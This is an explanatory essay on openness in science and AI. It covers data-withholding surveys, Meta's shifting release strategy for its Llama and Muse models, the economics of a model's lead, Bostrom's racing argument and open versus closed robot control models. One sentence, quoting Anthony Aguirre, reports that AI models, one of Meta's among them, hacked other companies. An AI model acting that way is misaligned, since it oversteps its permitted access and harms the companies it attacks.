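Eric Campbell of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published the best-known survey in 2002. They questioned researchers at the hundred US universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. Among geneticists who had asked colleagues for data, materials or information about published work, 47 percent had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 percent admitted refusing someone else.

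The 47 percent figure is the share of people making requests who were refused at least once, not the share of requests refused. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that colleagues refused about 10 percent of requests. If each request has a 10 percent chance of refusal, someone who makes six has a 47 percent chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). Among geneticists, 28 percent said that a refusal had left them unable to confirm published research.

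Among geneticists who had withheld something, 80 percent said it took too much effort to produce the material, 64 percent said they wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent said they wanted to protect their own. Academics who patent their results or start companies are also more likely to refuse requests. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, 23 percent said that someone had denied them material from published work.

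Surveys rely on memory and honesty, so later studies asked scientists for their data. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023), Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen emailed 1,634 scientists in 2022. Each had promised data "upon request" in a paper published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences or in Nature and its sister journals. The emails came from invented people who said they were about to start a doctorate. After one reminder, 54 percent of the scientists had replied, but only 14 percent had shared any data or agreed to. Scientists who opened the email were 7 percentage points less likely to reply to a sender with an American address if the sender had a Chinese name.

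Other researchers have had similar experiences:

- *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* cites a study of 1,792 papers that promised data on request, in which 6.9 percent of the authors supplied usable data.
- The team behind *Data sharing statements* emailed 419 clinical researchers who had made the same promise. A third replied, and 43 were able or willing to share without further conditions.
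- For *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, researchers asked brain-imaging scientists for results to combine with others. They got useful material from 29 percent of requests, and people they knew were more likely to answer.

The later studies measured different things from Campbell's, so their much worse rates are not directly comparable. Campbell's respondents were established scientists, who probably often wrote to people they knew. A stranger's email is easier to ignore, and the later studies count silence as failure. Some refusals are also legitimate. Of the 26 clinical researchers who refused outright, ten cited ethical or legal limits, and doctors cannot send patients' records to everyone who asks.

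Even so, both academics and companies share some of their work and withhold some. A company made AlphaFold 2, one of the most useful open tools in biology. Hundreds of university scientists, some publishing in the same family of journals that made an exception for AlphaFold 3, promised data and did not answer when someone asked for it. The two groups differ more in their reasons for withholding. An academic usually withholds data to save effort or to publish the next paper first, and loses interest in secrecy once that paper is out. Isomorphic has reason to withhold IsoDDE for as long as the model is worth money.

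### What journals, funders and rivals can enforce

Journals have the most power over authors before publication. In a 2013 survey of 1,165 life scientists, Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014), in *Codifying Collegiality*, found that 89 percent always submitted their data as an online supplement when a journal required it. After publication, an editor can do little about an author who ignores emails, so "available upon request" is a weak promise. *Care to share?* reports that some economics journals now employ a data editor who runs authors' code before publication. Nature could have required the same check for AlphaFold 3, but it did not require even confidential access to the code for reviewers.

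Funders can influence a scientist's next grant as well as the current one. Since 2003 the NIH has required applicants who want more than $500,000 a year to submit a plan for sharing data. In the 2013 survey, 65 percent of scientists said that NIH policies had encouraged sharing, compared with 35 percent for journal policies. Pham-Kanter and colleagues suggest that a rule for everyone helps because those who share no longer lose out to those who don't. For large genetic studies, the NIH also addressed the fear of losing credit by giving researchers who deposited their data a year in which only they could publish on it, and 77 percent submitted their first paper in that time. The NIH dropped the exclusive year from 2015, which Pham-Kanter and colleagues warned might make researchers delay.

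The sharing rules are weakly enforced. Thirty percent of scientists who reviewed grant applications gave no weight to the sharing plans. Only 4 percent of respondents had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional body about a colleague who refused to share, while 17 percent had stopped working with one. Universities have also had trouble enforcing rules that restrict sharing. Many require a legal agreement before a scientist sends materials to another laboratory, but 24 percent of respondents sometimes or always ignored this requirement, mainly because the paperwork took too long.

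None of these sanctions affects a company that funds its own research and doesn't need to publish in a journal. Only rivals put lasting pressure on DeepMind and Isomorphic, by building equivalent tools and giving them away. They can do this when the underlying data are public and the potential reward is large enough to attract money and talent. Nobody is likely to spend months recreating the missing measurements from an ordinary genetics paper, so for most academic data the funder's rules matter more than competition.

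## Llama and open release as a business strategy

Drug companies help pay for open protein models because they make their money from drugs, not from the models. Similarly, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes its money from advertising, and since 2023 it has given away several language models that were expensive to develop. It has changed its stance on openness more than once, usually when its commercial position had changed too.

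### From LLaMA to Llama 4

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers at universities, public bodies and non-profits. Meta said it would consider applications case by case and allow only noncommercial research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It hoped other researchers would find ways to reduce bias, abuse and invented facts. A week later somebody posted the whole model package on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that people copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Meta lost no sales, because it did not sell access to a language model. OpenAI did sell such access, and LLaMA had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tests.

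In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which affected only a few rivals of Meta's own size. Meta now said that access would make the models safer because developers and researchers could "stress test them, identifying and solving problems fast, as a community" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune contrasted this with Ilya Sutskever's prediction that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". Sutskever had said this in March, before Llama 2 came out, while explaining OpenAI's own secrecy, and three years later many people still disagree with him.

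Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made his fullest business case for open release in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he compared Llama to Linux, which had displaced proprietary versions of Unix. He wrote that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. Meta had already built a Llama-based assistant into its apps, so it needed a good model whether or not it released one. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed model in the same way. He also expected so much competition that releasing any one model would not give away much of an advantage. On safety, he argued that large institutions with more computing power could use open models to keep small malicious actors in check.

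A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in a July 2025 letter that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He gave safety as the reason, but Meta's position had also become much worse. Llama 4 had disappointed users that April, and Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted to raising the model's test scores with specially tuned versions it never released. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory.

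### The closed and open Muse models

Wang's laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. A few partners got a private preview, and everyone else could use the model only in Meta's products. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

Accounts of Meta's reasons differ. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* says that Meta cited safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to check that open versions added no new risk. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) said the more candid explanation was that Meta was trying to catch up and sharing its methods would have put it at too great a disadvantage. Meta also had to justify planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, up from about $72 billion in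 2025.

Over the summer Meta opened an API for outside developers and launched a coding tool, Muse Code. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) referred to "months of broad adoption" of both. Zuckerberg's assurance that Meta's business was not selling access was becoming outdated.

Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card. It has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Davison (2026) in *Meta launches open AI model*. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum and stand out from its rivals.

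The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In 2024 he had written mostly about costs and suppliers, but this essay was mainly about the concentration of power. He argued that AI beyond human ability would be dangerous in the hands of a few companies or governments, and that people with equally good AI would check one another. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them. This formally limits his control over releases, but he acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so the directors would be overseeing the person who controls it.

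PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems.

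On 12 October Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without releasing their weights. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would ever release them, though Wang told her it was "still committed to open source". Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models, although the weights of its own best models remained closed. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as version 1.2. Meta had withheld its weights for roughly two to three months and had launched version 1.3 six weeks before releasing them.

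Meta gave the open version extra safety training, since other people would run it without the safeguards Meta places around its own service. The licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists its main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys it needs a separate agreement if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month.
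- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The same terms cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's output. He expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

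### What a company gets for a model it gives away

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. A company that sells ink wants printers to be as cheap as possible. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that smart companies try to turn the complements of their products into cheap, interchangeable goods. For Meta, language models are a complement to advertising, because they give people more to do in its apps and help businesses make advertisements. Outsiders who work on an open model also find cheaper ways to run it, which saves Meta money when it serves the model to its own users. A volunteer wrote the program llama.cpp in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary computers, and it can now run Muse Spark Open. Nvidia has a simpler reason to want cheap, interchangeable models, since its customers need chips whichever model they choose.

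This reason for open release weakens once a company starts charging for the model, because the free copy competes with its own product, or if someone else is already giving away an equally good model. Both conditions applied to Meta by October 2026. Without that month's releases, by Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one.

A company can also gain by setting the standard that others build on. Chip makers tune their products to its designs, and new engineers already know its tools. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that Meta would be better off if the industry standardised on the tools it used, and in 2024 he credited the company's published server designs with saving it billions of dollars. But models are easier to replace than servers, because a developer can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Llama lost its leading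 position after one poor release. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta may recover. However, he considers the unusual licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

Openness also helps with hiring. Zuckerberg said in February 2024 that people want to work on open systems that many others will adopt, and Sutskever had privately cited recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to share its early work. The advantage fades when employers compete mainly on pay or when a company's models fall behind. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and those who accepted joined a laboratory whose first model was closed.

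Finally, a free model of equal quality pushes the price of a rival's model down towards the cost of running it. This hurts OpenAI and Anthropic more than Meta, because they depend on selling access. Meta does not give this as a reason for its releases, so the motive is inferred from who would lose money. However, Sam Altman's 2022 plan to discourage competitors with a free model shows that executives do think this way. The tactic fails if the free model is too far behind for customers to switch. It also becomes expensive for a company that sells access to its own models, and AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes subscriptions as a possible new source of revenue for Meta.

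These motives help explain the odd pair of releases in October. Meta loses few sales by openly releasing an older model, and the licence requires large businesses to negotiate before they can profit from it. Meta can therefore attract some developers and gain political credit for openness while charging for Muse Wonder.

### How many months of lead pay for a model

Suppose a company spends $600 million to train a model, then sells access to it and earns $100 million a month after paying for the computers that serve customers. Eventually someone releases an open model that is just as good. Customers leave or demand a much lower price, and the company's margin falls to zero.

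If F is the training cost, m is the monthly margin and L is the lead in months, the profit is m × L − F. The company breaks even when L = F ÷ m, which here is six months.

| Months before an open equal appears | Total margin | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | −$400 million |
| 4 | $400 million | −$200 million |
| 6 | $600 million | 0 |
| 9 | $900 million | +$300 million |
| 12 | $1,200 million | +$600 million |

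In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that competitors absorb innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". An advantage can be that valuable and still not cover the cost of training the model. In the example, the company recovers a third of the training cost during a two-month lead, and it would need to earn $300 million a month to recover all of it in that time.

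Margins seldom fall to zero immediately, because some customers value support or don't want the trouble of switching. Suppose the company keeps $20 million a month after the open model appears, and its own model stays useful for 18 months in all. Its profit in millions of dollars is then 100L + 20(18 − L) − 600. The company breaks even with a lead of only three months, so a seller with loyal customers can survive a much faster follower.

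The expected lead also affects how much a company will invest. Suppose that, in the simpler case, the company could also spend $1.2 billion on a better model that earns $150 million a month. This model would break even after eight months, but it would be more profitable than the cheaper one only if the lead lasted longer than a year. A company that expects a nine-month lead will therefore build the cheaper model, and one that expects a four-month lead will build neither unless it has another reason to want a model.

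Meta, governments, and companies that sell chips or cloud computing have reasons to train models besides selling them, but a start-up that sells only its model does not. If open models quickly catch up with each new model, only organisations that are already rich may keep training new ones. Open release does spread the use of models, but it could concentrate the ability to pay for the next one, although its supporters expect it to spread power.

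A short lead also makes it expensive to delay a launch for safety tests. For example, an equally capable open model might be due in seven months whatever the company does. The company would make a $100 million profit if it launched today, but with two more months of tests it would have only five months of sales and lose $100 million. Delay costs much less if rivals depend on distillation, because they cannot start copying the model until it is on sale, so the delay holds them back too.

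### Bostrom on openness and racing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom before Llama, separately considers openness about code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals, among other kinds. Bostrom expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, since existing technology costs little to copy and more people benefit if everyone can use it. Companies might make fewer discoveries if they cannot profit from them, but he noted that many publish anyway for other reasons, such as hiring.

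Bostrom was more worried about the period when a developer is close to building AI far more capable than people. If the leading developer is a year ahead, it can spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. If openness about code and science cuts the lead to two weeks, a developer that pauses for a month of tests will lose to one that does not. A safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable would put a developer at the same disadvantage. Bostrom concluded that this kind of openness could make the race so close that nobody could win while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance.

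Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a similar idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in their model chooses a level of safety, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the level of safety it chose. Having more teams can make disaster more likely, and so can letting teams know how far their rivals have got. The model leaves out important factors, including the chance that teams will agree to slow down together.

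Bostrom thought it was probably good for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals. He also recognised that sharing technology makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself. The case for openness depends partly on how much weight future generations are given. If openness brings advanced AI sooner, people alive today gain most from the speed. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept a delay in order to avoid a disaster.

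One reply is that a leader may use its lead for profit or for power over everyone else rather than for safety. Zuckerberg makes this argument, calling it the "most dangerous scenario" for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He proposes having many competing systems instead. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even bad cases, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

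The comparison works when both sides can use the same ability against each other. It works less well for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defence may take months to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge, but it could not recall the weights it had already released. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that Meta could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies.

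Zuckerberg also accepts more of Bostrom's reasoning than his conclusion suggests, and applies Bostrom's case for protecting a lead to countries. He warns that delaying releases by even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead, but adds that if American laboratories got more than a few months ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions".

Another reply is that secrecy delays competitors only briefly. Students rebuilt GPT-2 in about six months, and open developers caught up with Isomorphic's closed system on structure prediction in under five. This limits how much openness can intensify the race, but the effect could still matter because a few months could be enough for a good deal of testing. The effect also depends on which model a company opens. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights were already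 available, so releasing it probably did little to close the gap between the leaders. Releasing the weights and training methods of Muse Wonder would have been a better example of what worried Bostrom.

### Estimates of the value of open software and models

Bostrom's short-term benefits are large if economists' estimates are even roughly right. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) uses data on the open source code in companies' products and websites. It estimates the hours programmers would need to rewrite each package and multiplies them by wages. Writing all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion.

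People usually quote the larger figure, which is easy to misread. Without open source, many companies would buy a package from a supplier, share the cost or do without, rather than each write it from scratch, so the true loss would be much smaller. The method also values code by the effort of writing it, although a short program can be worth more than a long one. The smaller figure is too low because it ignores how many people use the code. Neither figure includes the cost of finding security flaws in a package that thousands of companies share.

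A 2021 study for the European Commission compared countries' economic growth with their programmers' contributions to open source projects. It estimated that the roughly €1 billion European companies spent on open source in 2018 had added €65 billion to €95 billion to the European Union's economy. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data, because a growing economy also employs more programmers.

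Both studies concern ordinary software. For AI models, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared prices, test scores and usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models. Open models scored about 90 percent as well as closed ones and cost much less, but closed models still handled about four-fifths of the text. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70 percent if users switched whenever an open model was cheaper and at least as good on tests. They estimated that such switching across the whole market would have saved users about $25 billion in 2025.

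OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they may not be typical of the market. Test scores also don't measure some things that businesses pay for, such as reliability, security and technical support. If customers stay with closed models for these reasons, some of the $25 billion pays for things they want.

The estimate also holds the supply of models fixed. In the break-even example, customers save the margin that the seller loses when an equally good open model appears. Users gain immediately, but if sellers respond by training fewer models or spending less on each one, users lose something later, and a single year's prices don't reflect that loss. The size of the loss depends on whether companies with other income, like Meta, keep paying for models they give away.

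## Robot control models, open weights and private data

Developers can often catch up with a leading language model because they train on much the same text, most of it from the web. Robotics has no shared dataset of that size, so companies that build robot control models have to record or simulate most of the movements they train on. A company can therefore publish a model's weights and still withhold the data its rivals would need to build a better one.

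### Learning from demonstrations

Most current robot control models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The language part is an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Training usually starts with demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the arm's movements several times a second. Each recording is called a trajectory. During training, the model receives one moment from a trajectory and predicts the arm's next movement. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the movement the arm actually made more likely.

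*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way for a language model to write a robot's movements as text. Seven numbers describe each movement: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. The method divides the range of each number into 256 steps. For example, if a single command could move the gripper up to 10 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. The model writes a line such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", and the robot's software converts it back into motion. The robots in the paper's tests received between three and ten commands a second.

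This format lets developers start with a model that has already learned from the web what a cup looks like and what "on the shelf" means, so they need robot data only to teach it how to move. OpenAI could train GPT-2 on 8 million existing web pages, but the web contains almost no record of the forces and joint angles involved in picking up a cup. People have to produce that record one attempt at a time. If each demonstration takes a minute, including putting the objects back, one person working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would record 120,000 a year and need more than eight years to reach a million.

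Simulators such as MuJoCo can produce movements much faster than physical robots can, but a real bag crumples and slips in ways that a simulated one does not. *Why Doesn't Physical AI Have Its Linux Moment?*, a March 2026 newsletter essay by The Industrial Brain, estimates that a model trained in simulation needs hours or weeks of further work on a physical robot before anyone would trust it near a production line. Simulation therefore reduces the need for real data but has not yet eliminated it.

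### The Open X-Embodiment experiment

One laboratory's data usually cover a single robot in one or two rooms. In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions, including Google DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley, combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into Open X-Embodiment. It had more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, all in one file format, and anyone could download it.

Pooling data from different laboratories might not have helped. The cameras stood in different places, and O'Neill and colleagues did not align the laboratories' coordinates, so the same seven-number command could produce quite different motions on two robots. They tested pooling with data from nine kinds of robot arm and 3,600 trials on six robots. They used two existing Google models, RT-1, which had 35 million parameters, and RT-2, which had 55 billion and had already learned from web images and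 text. They called the versions trained on pooled data RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

The first tests involved five laboratories with little data of their own, on tasks such as routing a cable and opening doors. RT-1-X beat the model that each laboratory had built for its own robot in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50 percent higher. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the results were less encouraging:

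| Robot and place of test | Earlier model for this data | RT-1, this robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot, Google | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Pooling data from different robots made the small model worse in all three places, apparently because it was too small to learn from such varied data. O'Neill and colleagues write that the large model, RT-2-X, did better than RT-1, but it was clearly ahead only at Stanford. Even there, it is uncertain whether pooling caused the improvement, because RT-2-X was also far larger than RT-1 and had learned from web data.

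A fairer comparison is between RT-2 and RT-2-X, which were the same size. The team tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in Google's. RT-2, trained only on Google's data, succeeded 27.3 percent of the time, and RT-2-X succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. When the team retrained RT-2-X without the WidowX recordings, its success rate fell to 42.8 percent, so most of the gain came from the WidowX data. Pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time and RT-2-X 61 percent.

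Sharing data gave a robot new skills, which is the strongest evidence in this field that openness speeds up research. Sharing helped most where a laboratory had little data of its own or could train a very large model. Few universities could train such a model, and Google released the weights of RT-1-X but not those of the larger RT-2-X.

### Open models and the LeRobot library

In June 2024, a group led from Stanford and Berkeley released OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 970,000 trajectories from the pool. Its developers reported that it beat the closed RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, though it was about an eighth of the size. They ran the comparison themselves, but they tested both models on the same robots.

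In late 2024 Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, announced π0, a model that could fold laundry and clear tables and worked on several types of robot. The company released the weights and code on 4 February 2025. It warns users in its notes that it built π0 for its own robots and that the model "may or may not work for you". A language model works on any sufficiently powerful computer, but someone who downloads π0 may have a different robot arm, with cameras in different places. They usually have to record new demonstrations and fine-tune the model before it does anything useful.

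The company has since become slower to share, or has stopped:

- It announced π0.5, which can clean a kitchen it has never seen, in April 2025 and released the weights in September.
- Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6 in November 2025. The model improves through practice on real tasks as well as from demonstrations.
- It announced π0.7 in April 2026. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, wrote at the time that outsiders could check the company's main claims only if it released weights, test programs or data.

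In late August 2026 the directory LLM Reference listed only π0 and π0.5 as open. The directory is compiled automatically and could have missed a release, but the pattern resembles Meta's, with older models open and newer ones private.

Nvidia has released several versions of GR00T, a control model for humanoid robots. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026) describes the July release of version 1.7 through LeRobot, Hugging Face's free library for training and running robot models. Nvidia also added a tool for recording demonstrations in a standard format. Nvidia calls GR00T 1.7 the first open robot model suitable for commercial use, although the robot model π0.5 already had a permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

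Hugging Face started LeRobot in May 2024. The number of robot datasets on its site grew from 1,145 at the end of that year to more than 58,000 by May 2026, making robotics the site's largest dataset category. Companies, universities and hobbyists contribute. The count is a poor measure of quality, since one dataset may hold a few dozen attempts to pick up a block with a cheap desktop arm and another may hold hundreds of hours of work. NVIDIA offers a collection with more than 350,000 real and simulated trajectories. A shared format makes such recordings easier to combine, but the robots still differ from one another, as the Open X-Embodiment team found.

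### Gemini Robotics and other restricted models

Google DeepMind divides robot control between two kinds of model and releases one more widely than the other. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, analyzes video, plans the steps of a task and detects when each is finished. A vision-language-action (VLA) model then moves the robot. The reasoning model became available to all developers in September 2025 (Byrne and Xia, 2025, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*). The VLA released the same day went only to "select partners" (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*).

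DeepMind kept this division for version 2 in July 2026 and again on 10 November, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Other developers can join a waitlist to test the movement models.

| Model | Latest release or announcement | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | Anyone, on their own machines |
| π0 and π0.5 | February and September 2025 | Anyone, on their own machines |
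| GR00T 1.7 | July 2026 (in LeRobot) | Anyone, on their own machines |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | July 2026 | Any developer, through Google's API |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | July 2026 | Testers whom Google has approved |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November 2026 | Google's robotics partners |
| π*0.6 and π0.7 | November 2025 and April 2026 | Physical Intelligence, as far as is known |

Figure and Tesla are more restrictive still. They build their own humanoids and develop the models that control them, so they have little need for outside developers. Google does not make its own humanoids and relies on companies such as Apptronik for them, so it has a reason to share at least with partners.

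*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that Google's publicly available reasoning model can pass its instructions to any VLA. A laboratory could therefore use Google's model to plan a task and an open model such as GR00T to carry it out. The laboratory would still depend on Google for the planning, and Google could change the price or withdraw the service.

### What outsiders can compare

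DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40 to 80 percent would count as a 100 percent gain. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The earlier model had failed every attempt at both tasks.

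Such figures are hard to compare even within one company. In July, according to gmagazine, DeepMind reported 32 percent for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task. If the November baseline scored zero, the robot, the objects or the older model must have been different. Small changes in how people instruct a robot also affect results. In a demonstration of π0.7 with an air fryer, Machine Herald reports, the robot succeeded in 5 percent of attempts at first and in 95 percent after someone spent half an hour rewording the instructions. A developer who published only the second number would mislead a buyer, even though the number is true.

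In 2025 the university project RoboArena tried to solve this problem. Evaluators at seven institutions, using the same kind of robot arm, ran more than 600 head-to-head trials of seven models without a fixed list of tasks. None of the seven was Google's. An outside laboratory would need access from Google to add Gemini Robotics 2.5, but it can download and test π0.5 or GR00T without asking anyone. The old comparison between OpenVLA and RT-2-X is therefore of limited help in 2026. It is reasonable to guess that the best closed models are ahead, since their developers have more money and data, but nobody outside the companies can measure the gap well.

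In the best-known result from a closed model, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a success rate of 96 percent. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. At 96 percent, a robot that handled 500 brackets in a shift would get 20 wrong, and someone would have to notice and correct each one. That error rate may be too high for a line that stops whenever a part is missing, even if it is acceptable in a trial.

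### Weights, data, robots and experience

A company that downloads π0.5 gets the model but not the recordings it was trained on, so it can adapt the model to its own robot much more easily than it can train a better successor. Open weights alone are therefore not enough to erase a leader's advantage within months. Leaders did lose their advantage that quickly in protein structures, where the measurements were public. If the break-even calculation for language models were applied to robots, private movement data would lengthen the seller's lead.

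The amount of data a follower needs is changing, however. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. Sacra's analyst note *Physical Intelligence open source flywheel* cites Physical Intelligence's estimate that users can adapt π0 with 1 to 20 hours of recordings. A small firm can collect that much. gmagazine reports that after this extra training, On-Device 2 succeeded in 53.3 percent of attempts on the SO101, an inexpensive arm popular with hobbyists. Its predecessor managed 6.7 percent, but the new rate is still far too low for factory use. Adapting a model with so little data also depends on broad earlier training, which only a few organisations can pay for. A large private collection seems most useful for that earlier training, and less useful to a company that wants one arm to do one job.

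Hardware is a weaker advantage than it used to be. The Industrial Brain argues that what a model learns on one maker's arm does not carry over to another's without a lot of engineering, which would tie every model to a particular robot. Results from closed models suggest that this is becoming less true. Parada reports that tasks from the training data of one two-armed robot also worked on Apptronik's humanoid, and vice versa. But robots remain expensive, and even designs that hobbyists can build cost up to $5,000, so hardware limits how many people can take part even when a model's weights are free.

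Experience in real workplaces is probably the hardest thing to copy. Factory robots encounter problems that are easily missed in a laboratory, where the person recording demonstrations chooses the objects and the lighting. These include a bent bracket, an overfull bin or a glove left in the way, and each failure is a training example that a competitor does not have. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. π*0.6 is an attempt to make learning from such experience part of ordinary training. If this works, a company with thousands of robots at work will improve faster than one with ten, and will sell more robots as a result.

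A larger fleet could plausibly give a robot supplier a lasting advantage, but nobody has published figures showing that it does. A factory owner may also refuse to let the supplier keep recordings of its production line. If customers own the recordings, they could pool them, as laboratories did for Open X-Embodiment, though competing car makers would need a good reason to share theirs.

### Who gains from free weights

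Nvidia benefits no matter which robot maker succeeds. Developers train control models on its chips, its simulators run on its graphics cards, and it sells Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot. Nvidia has connected Jetson Thor to LeRobot's software for Reachy 2, an open source humanoid. Spencer Huang, who directs Nvidia's robotics products, argues that the field will never grow if companies restrict access to broadly trained models, and that most people should adapt one rather than train their own. He is right that few laboratories could afford the training. Wider use of free models would also bring Nvidia more hardware customers.

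Open release brings users to the site of Hugging Face, which has also bought Pollen Robotics, the maker of the Reachy robot. Small robot makers get a model they could not have built. Without such a model, according to Physical Intelligence, a company that wants a robot to do a practical job must first write its own controllers, collect its own data and train its own model.

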